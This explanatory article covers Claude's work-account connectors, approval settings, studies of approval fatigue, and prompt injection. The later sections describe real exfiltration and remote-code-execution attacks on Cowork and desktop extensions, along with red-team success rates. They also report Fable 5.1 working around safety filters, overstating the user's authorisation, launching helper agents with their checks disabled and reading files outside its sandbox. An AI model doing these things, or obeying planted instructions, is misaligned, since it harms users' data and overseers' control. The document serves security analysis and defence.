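Anthropic shared the standard with its competitors from the start. On launch day, the maintainers listed support in Claude, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block) and a test version of Microsoft's programming editor, Visual Studio Code. ChatGPT was to follow that week. Amazon's cloud division, JetBrains and the team behind Google's programming tool Antigravity said they would explore it.

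By May, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* also included the programming tools Cursor, Postman and MCPJam. The July version added three more products. The most important for office workers was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could now show other companies' apps in the same way as Claude. Google's Gemini was in neither version, but volunteers maintain the list, so it may have gaps.

AAIF reported in April that OpenAI had made MCP Apps the standard way for outside developers to build interactive apps for ChatGPT. When no connector has a suitable interface, Claude can draw its own chart or diagram. According to AAIF, this feature also runs on MCP Apps.

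Tool makers have their own reason to take part, because an interface keeps their product recognizable inside someone else's chatbot. When Claude reports on an Asana project in plain text, Asana's design and brand disappear, and the product becomes, in AAIF's words, "a boring, flat database". Andrew Harvard, a designer at Block, expects people to work through one trusted agent instead of switching between products. If he is right, a company without an interface in that agent could become invisible to its customers.

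The shared standard also makes it harder for Anthropic to keep business customers through its apps alone, because Asana can offer the same board in ChatGPT or Copilot. TechInformed argued that AI companies would instead have to compete on how well they manage identity, permissions and administrators' oversight. That seems right for the tools on Anthropic's list, because their makers have good reason to offer them in as many chatbots as possible.

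The maintainers promised that developers could reach many products "without writing a single line of client-specific code". That is slightly overstated, because an app that needs its own fixed web address, for example to let users sign in, has to follow each host's rules for that address, and the rules for Claude and ChatGPT differ. Each host also decides whether an app can fill the screen. For a simple chart or board, though, one version should work everywhere.

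A more noticeable limit in the first months was that each new tool call replaced the interface with a new one. If a user filtered a large dashboard and then asked for one more change, Claude drew a new dashboard instead of adjusting the old one. Salomon and Yosef said in April that they were working on a way for the agent to operate an interface that was already open.

### Its place in the current version of MCP

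The latest version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, was the first to give extensions a formal place in the standard, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, although many products already used them. MCP Apps is one of the official extensions, along with others such as Tasks, which handles long-running work. SEP-1865 now has the status "Final".

MCP Apps remains an optional extension. Extensions are off until a developer turns them on, and they work only if both the host and the server support them. A chatbot can comply fully with MCP without ever showing an interface, so servers still need to return useful text.

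The July version also changed how a host signals to a server that it can show interfaces. Previously, the host sent this information once, in an exchange when the two connected. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of that exchange, and the host now includes the information in every request. Any of a company's machines can therefore answer a request without a record of earlier messages, which makes a busy server cheaper and simpler to run. Users of the project board would see no difference.

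On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 servers in Claude's connectors directory. Anthropic did not say how many had an interface. Its help page on interactive connectors names eight of the original nine as examples, omitting monday.com.

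## Whose authority Claude uses in a work account

When Claude posts a Slack message for a project manager, it normally works through the manager's own Slack account, so it can do no more in Slack than the manager can. The employer and the manager can each restrict Claude further.

### What signing in gives Claude

When a manager connects Slack through OAuth, Claude "inherits each person's permissions from the connected service", according to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*. If the manager can't open the directors' private channel, neither can Claude. The same rule can give Claude more access than it needs. If a finance director who can open every salary file connects the file store, Claude can open those files too, even if it only works on the travel budget.

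A service can also limit Claude to part of what the person's account can do. Slack divides access into scopes, each covering certain kinds of action. The scope `chat:write` lets an AI product send and schedule messages, while searching private channels and searching direct messages each require a separate scope. Claude can take an action only if the person is allowed to take it and a granted scope covers it. Slack also requires every AI product to connect through a registered app, which the administrators of a company's Slack can approve and manage, so the employer can control access before any setting in Claude applies.

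Interactive apps give Claude no extra access, and Anthropic requires the same approvals for Claude's actions in them as in any other connector.

### When the access is not personal

Some companies build their own connectors, perhaps to an inventory database, and secure them with one fixed key instead of separate sign-ins. Claude then sends the same key for every user and can reach whatever that key allows. A warehouse trainee and the head of purchasing would see the same records. The database's log would probably show the key rather than the person who made the request.

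An Owner can also authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, so that members get access automatically when they first log in. This feature is in beta on Team and Enterprise plans. It saves each employee a sign-in, but it also skips the step where they see and agree to what Claude will be able to do. Each member's own access limits in the connected service should still apply, since the only exception Anthropic mentions is shared credentials.

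Claude can also work in a shared Slack channel, where several people give it requests. If Claude starts a job there on its own, such as a scheduled routine, it uses connections that belong to the channel. It uses a member's personal connectors only for that member's requests, so a colleague can't use the finance director's access by asking in the same channel. Anthropic says Claude records what it does with those personal connectors under the member's name.

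### Which setting decides

Before Claude can post in Slack, the request has to pass up to five layers of control:

1. Slack refuses the post if the manager may not write in that channel, whatever the settings in Claude.
2. On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner can set each of a connector's actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organisation.
3. On Enterprise plans, administrators can also give groups of staff different roles, so that the press office can post in Slack and the interns can't.
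4. Each member can choose an approval setting, within the limits that the organisation has set.
5. Claude Cowork has its own modes, and on business plans a stricter rule for write actions, which change something in the connected service.

The strictest setting generally applies. If the Owner chooses "Needs approval" for sending Slack messages and a role is set to "Always allow", Claude has to ask before sending, and the member can't turn that requirement off. No setting in Claude can give a person more access than Slack does.

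Roles are an exception to the strictest-wins rule. When an employee belongs to two groups with different roles, Anthropic applies the more permissive role to each action. An administrator therefore can't stop someone from posting by adding a restrictive role. They have to change the role that allows posting, remove the person from the group with that role, or restrict posting for everyone.

Anthropic enforces these limits on its own servers, so they also apply on a phone. They don't cover connectors that an employee runs on their own computer. An employee could also try to connect the company's Slack to a personal Claude account, where the employer's restrictions wouldn't apply. Owners of Enterprise plans can prevent this for accounts on the company's verified web domains.

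#### The stricter rule for write actions in Cowork

On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic by default requires members to approve Cowork's write actions for each task, and Cowork ignores any "Always allow" preference they saved earlier. An organisation can change this default only in its Cowork settings, not through roles.

Cowork exempts a read-only action from approval only if the connector labels it as read-only. Most connectors that companies build themselves have no such labels, so Claude has to ask before even a harmless search. This is cautious, but it means people have more prompts to click through.

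#### Manual, Auto and Skip

Cowork users also choose how often Claude checks with them. In Manual mode, Claude asks the user. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions in the user's place. In Skip mode, Claude acts without either check, except where this table notes. The table is based on Anthropic's guide to Cowork.

| Approval setting | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, usually without the automated check | Goes ahead |
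| Needs approval | Claude asks | Goes ahead unless the automated check flags a risk | Goes ahead |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

"Needs approval" therefore doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything. This matters more now that Auto is becoming the standard mode. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic planned to make Auto the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans from the last week of October. Most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in Manual.

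Anthropic's guides are inconsistent about whether Claude asks before taking an action that administrators have capped at "Needs approval". The guide to roles says that Claude "asks before each call", but the guide to Cowork says that such actions can run without a prompt in Auto. The guides also don't explain whether the stricter rule for write actions still produces a prompt in Auto. An Owner who relies on that prompt should test it or turn Auto off for the organisation.

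"Always ask" is the clearest choice for someone who wants to see every message before it goes out. Anthropic is still introducing the setting, so not everyone has it yet. It applies only to the action it was chosen for, and selecting "Always allow" later, even on a phone, cancels it.

### A delay notice, from Box to Slack

Suppose a manager who is preparing to open a showroom works with Claude in Manual mode and writes, "Read the supplier's letter in Box, check what it does to our dates in Asana and tell the showroom channel."

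Claude finds the letter because the manager has access to that folder. The supplier will deliver the display screens on 24 March instead of 10 March. In Asana, Claude sees that the fitters are due on 12 March and that the showroom opens on 20 March. The manager has set reading in Box and Asana to "Always allow", so Claude has not asked for approval yet. It then writes a notice saying that the screens will arrive after the planned opening. The next step depends on the approval setting for sending Slack messages.

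| Setting | What happens to the notice | Who reads it before the channel does |
|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | Claude shows it and waits for the manager to allow or deny it | The manager |
| Always allow | In a chat, Claude posts it at once. In Cowork on a business plan, the manager still has to approve write actions for the task | In a chat, possibly nobody |
| Blocked | Claude can't use the action. It can leave the text in the conversation for the manager to copy | The manager |

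If Claude posts the notice, the manager appears as the author. Slack issues tokens that let an app act on the user's behalf, and Anthropic warns Cowork users to be careful with "messages sent as you". Two other companies describe how such connections work for their own agents. Treasure AI tells customers that the agent's messages carry the authorising person's name and avatar, and according to Redpanda's *Slack Managed MCP Server*, messages appear as the user and "not as a shared bot". Colleagues can't tell from the name whether the manager wrote the notice, approved it or never saw it.

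An administrator can find out more from Slack, which links each request to the app that made it and keeps audit logs of MCP activity. These should show that the post came through Claude. To learn whether the manager approved it, the company needs Anthropic's records. Owners can stream Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own monitoring systems, although Anthropic warns that this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. Enterprise customers can also retrieve Cowork sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies records to a company's own software. In January, these records didn't include any Cowork activity.

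A small company that has set up neither may have only the conversation. The manager can delete a Cowork task, which removes it from the task history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.

### Connector, browser and screen

Claude can access an account with or without a connector. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector. If there isn't one, it may open the service's website in a browser. As a last resort, it controls the screen, clicking and typing in the programs on the user's computer. This order puts faster, more reliable methods first. For example, Claude can fetch Slack messages through the connector in seconds, but it takes much longer and makes more mistakes when it has to click through Slack on the screen.

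Claude can use the user's own browser, through the Claude in Chrome extension, or a browser built into the Claude desktop app. Anthropic's 26 August 2026 announcement, *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, gives a portal without a connector as an example of where the built-in browser can be used. In Chrome, Claude works with the accounts the user has already signed in to. The built-in browser starts without any logins, but users can sign in there or import their login cookies from another browser.

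Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that every site on the import list starts out selected, and users have to clear the ones they don't want. The list puts banking, email and sign-in sites first and labels them. Any site the user signs in to remains available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on that computer. Someone who signs in to a supplier's portal to download one invoice therefore gives Claude lasting access to the portal, without seeing a list of scopes as they would when signing in to Slack. Owners can turn off the import or the whole browser.

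| Route | Where the access comes from | How narrowly the user can limit it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | An OAuth sign-in, or in some cases a shared key | To single actions, such as reading but not sending | Approval settings and the Owner's restrictions |
| Built-in browser | Logins the user made or imported there | Mainly to chosen websites | Permission on the first visit, blocked sites, automated checks on actions |
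| Claude in Chrome | The user's existing logins | To chosen websites, or one action at a time | Approval of a plan, extra questions before sensitive actions, a list of forbidden actions |
| Screen | Programs on the user's computer | To chosen programs | Permission for each program, a blocklist, scans for prompt injection |

In Chrome's Manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use and the steps it will take. After the user approves it, Claude works independently within the plan but still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take even with the user's permission, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting messages.

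Screen control has the weakest boundaries. No sandbox separates Claude from the user's programs, and Claude can see whatever appears in the screenshots it takes. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default and trains Claude to avoid risky operations, but says these safeguards aren't perfect. On business plans, screen control doesn't work in tasks started with the "Cowork" option. Anthropic is gradually adding screen control to a newer version of Claude that combines chat and Cowork, where an Owner has to turn it on.

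The Owner's restrictions on connectors don't apply to the other routes. If an Owner blocks Claude from sending messages through the Slack connector but leaves Slack's website open to Claude's browser, a person or Claude could still try to send the notice there. To close both routes, the Owner also has to block the site in the browser controls. In a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem, in which an agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

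### How people use approvals

An approval prompt protects the user only if someone reads it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since published figures on this, but they come mostly from Claude Code, so they show how programmers behave and are a less certain guide to office workers.

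#### The February study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses complete Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's API. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

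Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but do so by watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent with this, but can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Users also interrupted for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone.

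A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to the risk in a work account. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A connector for Slack or email is partly for sending messages, so irreversible actions will make up a larger share of what Claude does there.

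#### The August experiment

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

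Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding human review would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make Auto the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". Even so, the gap is too large for these objections to account for, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. Willison noted that Auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through.

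Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Approving each step or approving a plan

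In the same data, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, although the two figures don't measure the same thing, since someone may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

Plans also concern the decisions that people tend to make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions by Claude, and sometimes more than 100. Few people will study 100 approval prompts, and doing so might take as much work as doing the job alone, so Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

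Claude writes a plan before doing the work, so the person approving it can't check the result. In the showroom example, the plan might read, "Read the letter, compare the dates, post a notice." The manager could sensibly approve this, but if Claude then misread the letter, the manager would end up wrongly telling the channel that the screens will arrive on 14 March. A prompt before posting would at least show the date to the manager, who might know it was wrong.

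The automated check would be unlikely to help, because it looks for dangers such as data theft, prompt injection and destructive commands, and a short notice with a wrong date looks like any other message. Claude sometimes asks for clarification when it is unsure, including in 16.4% of turns on the most complex Claude Code tasks. But it has no reason to ask if it has confidently misread the date.

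Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It told NIST that reviewing a plan does not replace approval of individual actions, and that a plan is useful only if it is short enough to read. In the February study, it cautioned that an agent's software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

Many office tasks also involve few write actions, so approving each one is more practical than in programming. Claude might read twenty files to produce one Slack message. If only sending needs approval, the manager sees a single prompt with the text that colleagues will receive. That seems the best arrangement for messages and other actions that reach people immediately. But if Claude is creating forty Asana tasks, forty prompts would bring the fatigue back, and the manager would do better to review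 the whole list once before Claude creates anything.

### Who answers for a wrong message

Anthropic's safety guide for Cowork holds users responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf. If the notice goes out with the wrong date and a colleague pays to rebook the fitters, the manager is responsible under the guide, whether they approved the notice without checking it or chose "Always allow" months earlier and never saw it.

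Anthropic's rule that developers are responsible for the content of their apps doesn't help here, because Slack correctly delivered the date that Claude had written. In its guidance for the server, Slack asks customers to use their judgement about what they connect and warns that AI products will have access to their Slack data. The guidance doesn't cover mistakes in what an AI product writes.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, sets out the company's general position in five principles: keeping humans in control, aligning agents with human values, securing their interactions, being transparent and protecting privacy. In its main example of human control, a user lets Claude read a calendar freely but requires approval before Claude sends an invitation. It adds that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and limits around it, its tools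 and the environment in which it runs, and that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". This explains who can help prevent a mistake but doesn't settle who bears the losses if one occurs.

Holding users responsible is reasonable when they control the settings. On a business plan, users share that control. An Owner decides which actions are available and may have connected the service for everyone, and Anthropic chooses the mode new tasks start in. An employee who has never changed a setting could find a message under their name that they neither wrote nor approved. Anthropic's safety guide refers to "users" and does not divide responsibility between the employee and the employer.

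Security rules don't fill the gap either. Anthropic pointed out to NIST that the usual US definition of a cybersecurity incident covers acts "without lawful authority". An agent that misunderstands its user may have that authority, because the user granted it access. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions. The agent deletes every email that meets either, without any break-in or malfunction. Anthropic asked NIST to develop terms for such failures, and acknowledged that whether something counts as a failure often depends on what the user intended.

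Anthropic wrote that when one agent hands part of a task to another, it is an unsolved question which permissions the second should inherit. If the second agent passes work to a third, it is equally unclear whether the user's credentials should be passed along too.

In practice, the manager will have to correct the notice, because colleagues see the manager's name on it. Whether the employer can blame the manager, or recover the rebooking fee from anyone else, depends on their contracts and on local law. In a dispute, the company may be able to use the records to show when the manager approved the message, if the manager did, but if Claude sent it under "Always allow", the company can show only that someone had permitted messages of that kind in advance.

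## Hostile instructions and mistakes: what tests and incidents have shown

In the showroom example, the supplier's letter was genuine and Claude misread it. Someone posing as a supplier could send a letter with hidden instructions for Claude. If Claude followed them, it would act with the manager's access and under the manager's name. Security researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on Claude Cowork two days after its release, and Anthropic has since published measurements of how often such attacks succeed.

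### Why connected accounts raise the stakes

Prompt injection is most dangerous when the same agent can read private data, read text written by outsiders, and send information out. If any one of these is missing, an attacker has much less to gain. For example, an agent that can't send information out might still give its user a false answer, but it can't leak payroll data to an outsider.

Ordinary work tools often supply all three.

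| Tool | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Internal channels and direct messages | Messages from guests and clients, pasted emails | Posting a message |
| Shared files | Contracts, budgets, staff records | Documents from suppliers or job applicants | Saving to a folder that outsiders can open |
| Calendar | Meeting notes and guest lists | Invitations from other companies | Sending or editing an invitation |

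The combination can also arise across several tools. Hostile text might arrive in a calendar invitation, the private data might be in Box, and Claude might send the data out through Slack. Anthropic warned in a May 2026 engineering report, *How we contain Claude across products*, that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data". It can review Slack's server before listing it in the directory, but not every message that a stranger will write.

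Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on that model's tests, describes an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes. The email could work against every agent that summarises it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a prompt injection against a chatbot leaks a conversation, while one against Cowork can let the attacker steal files, send messages as the user and schedule the attack to repeat. Anthropic adds that an agent may reload a hostile instruction every time it starts if the instruction gets into its saved memory or working folder.

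In its current guide, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic names two conditions for a successful attack. Claude must be able to read content from sources the user doesn't trust, and it must be able to take actions that could harm the user. Removing either condition makes an attack harder. For example, a manager might let Claude read clients' emails but not send anything while it does so.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro suggests a stricter rule in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. An agent should use only two of four capabilities at once: communicating externally, reading sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long term. A manager who has Claude read suppliers' letters, search staff files and post in Slack breaks this rule. Few office agents would be very useful if they followed it, and Schneider accepts a higher risk if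 people take it knowingly.

### PromptArmor's finding in Cowork

On 14 January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork copy a user's files to an attacker's account. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user gave Claude a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates and asked Claude to analyse it. The theft then needed no further approval, and the stolen file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

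PromptArmor first exploited the flaw with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then used the same flaw to get Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, even though that model was better at resisting prompt injections.

PromptArmor gave no numerical severity score, but The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* called the flaw critical. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) called the attack a "creative workaround" for Anthropic's restrictions on outgoing traffic. PromptArmor used files prepared for the demonstration and did not report a theft from a real customer.

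The weakness was older than Cowork. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found it in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that after PromptArmor published its report, Anthropic said it would update Cowork's virtual machine.

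By May, Anthropic had fixed the flaw and explained it publicly. Its filter had checked where data was going, but not whose account would receive it. The new filter accepts only requests from the user's own session. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything a program can do there, and that an attacker may use this access in ways the company hadn't planned for.

PromptArmor warned that connectors were "a major risk surface", although the attack did not involve them. Gal Moyal of Noma Security told Apostol that an attacker could also use a victim's connected services to delete or alter data, send emails and publish posts under the victim's name.

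Cowork's isolation apparently failed again in July. *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), from the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes a flaw that let Cowork read files elsewhere on the user's computer, including login keys for servers and cloud services. It reports that Anthropic addressed the problem and that about 500,000 users were exposed, though exposure doesn't mean that anyone took their files. This evidence is weaker than PromptArmor's because an AI system wrote the OECD's summary.

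### LayerX's finding in desktop extensions

On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude's desktop extensions, which are MCP servers that users install on their own computers. The interactive apps are separate from these extensions. They normally rely on servers run by the tool makers, and they show their pages in a sandboxed frame.

LayerX warned in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that Claude Desktop extensions ran without a sandbox and with full system privileges. Text in a calendar event could lead Claude to misuse a more powerful extension and give an outsider control of the computer. The outsider could then read any file, steal stored passwords and change system settings. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

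LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale for severity. The score came from LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It reflects the damage an attack could do, which nobody seriously disputed, but it is not an independent assessment.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson said that the victim would have to install the tools on purpose and allow them to run without prompts. LayerX stressed that no prompt appeared during the attack. Both accounts can be true, because a user who has turned prompts off won't see one. If so, the two companies disagree about whether that earlier permission should cover an action triggered by a stranger's calendar event.

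Anthropic still tells users that extensions on their computers run "with the same permissions as any other program you run", and recommends verified extensions from its directory. The OECD's monitor classifies the LayerX finding as an incident, its label for events that have caused harm. But its AI-written entry, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, identifies no victim, so the case is better described as a demonstrated vulnerability.

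### How often attacks succeed in tests

Anthropic tests its models on staged tasks, such as summarising an inbox that contains a hidden instruction. It reports the share of attacks that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. The second figure is usually much higher, because an attacker with 200 tries at a scenario needs only one success.

The results also depend on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic uses "probes" to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and Auto mode separately checks Claude's actions.

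#### From February to June

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and its system card on 5 February. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts to attack the model with hostile instructions succeeded in a coding test. When Claude controlled a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's later screen-control test had 14 scenarios, and these two rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they probably show the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

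In May, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded in a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The success rate rose to between 5% and 6% when the attacker made 100 attempts, adapting to the model's responses. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

#### Fable 5.1 in September

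Anthropic published more detailed results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The model's successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each cell of this table gives the share of successful attempts, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without probes | With safeguards |
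|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use in Cowork | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguards were probes in the first three tests, and probes plus Auto mode in the browser test.

Only two of 2,800 attempted attacks on screen control succeeded, which suggests it has become much safer since February. But a low success rate can also reflect weak attacks, as the coding tests show. Gray Swan supplied both automated attackers for those tests and trained one for longer and on more varied attacks. That stronger attacker broke 36 of the 40 scenarios even with probes on. The 0% attack success rate that Opus 4.6 achieved in February may therefore reflect the attacks Anthropic tried as much as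 the model's strength.

All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's safety system can pass it to Opus 4.8, and about 64% of the requests in this test went there. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic's safeguard against hacking thus exposed users to the older model's weakness to prompt injection, and the company says it is working on how these safeguards interact.

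Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained its attackers on the same scenarios it used to test the models. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up Claude, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The browser test is closer to everyday use of Cowork, and its result of zero with safeguards is good. But the testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. The result also doesn't apply to every connector, because auto mode skips its check on actions that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. Under that setting, the probes and the model's own training could be the only defenses against an injection that tries to send a Slack message.

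#### Gray Swan's own test

The best outside evidence is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, created with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

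Attackers had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Their success rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1% for screen control, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Tool use is the closest of these to a connector, so the 0.0% result is encouraging for the interactive apps. Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time after fifteen attempts against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

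Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while some competitors may have had extra safeguards. This makes Claude's lead more convincing. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. Although Gray Swan ran the test, the results appear in Anthropic's own system card.

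#### When the user delivers the attack

These tests hide the hostile instruction in something Claude reads. In an internal exercise in February, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out login details. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

Claude's training and filters are designed to catch instructions that conflict with what the user wants. Here the user had entered the instruction, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude can open and where it can send data would have worked. In an office, a colleague's harmless-looking "try this prompt" email may therefore be more dangerous than hidden text in a supplier's letter.

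### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a rate of about 1% that Anthropic reported with its defences in place. If 200 attempts each had an independent 1% chance of success, the calculation would be:

```
Chance that all 200 fail:         0.99^200 ≈ 0.13
Chance of at least one success:   1 − 0.13 = 0.87
```

The attacker would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. A user who opens 200 documents has a lower chance of falling victim, since most documents contain no attack.

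Real attempts are also not independent. Some tasks are easy to exploit and others are very hard, so successes cluster. An attacker who fails once may also fail with the next ten versions of the same idea, or may learn from the failures and improve.

In the September coding test, with probes on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 18. Rates measured over repeated attempts, such as Gray Swan's figures for fifteen tries, are therefore a better guide than an extrapolation from a single-attempt rate.

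Clustering also carries a risk for companies. Employees often use the same connectors, settings and templates, so an attack that works on one person's account may well work on their colleagues' too.

### Harm without an attacker

The best-documented misbehaviour without an attacker comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Fable 5.1, including test runs. Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

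This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At a company where Claude produces 100,000 responses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly ten cases daily. Anthropic's engineers use Claude differently from most office staff, so the figure can't predict the rate elsewhere. But it shows that Claude can exceed its permission even when nobody is trying to trick it.

An outside testing partner also caught the model reading files beyond its sandbox. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed it.

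Reports from ordinary users are less certain. The story of 11 gigabytes lost on Cowork's first day remains unconfirmed. Tech Brew's report that Claude confused Google accounts is first-hand evidence of an error, but not of lost mail. Anthropic has since added a prompt before permanent deletions, but it doesn't apply when Claude controls the screen.

None of these cases involves a wrong message sent through a connector. Such mistakes could easily go unreported, because an employee who corrects a date in Slack has little reason to tell Anthropic or a journalist. They are also hard to spot in logs. Anthropic observes that even a successful injection may be logged only as an authorised request, and a message with an accidental error would look just as normal.

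### Who should make connected agents safe

The LayerX finding set off a dispute about who must prevent such attacks. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez held users mainly responsible. She told CSO Online that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them, so the security boundary is set by those choices and their computer's existing protections (*Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges*, 2026).

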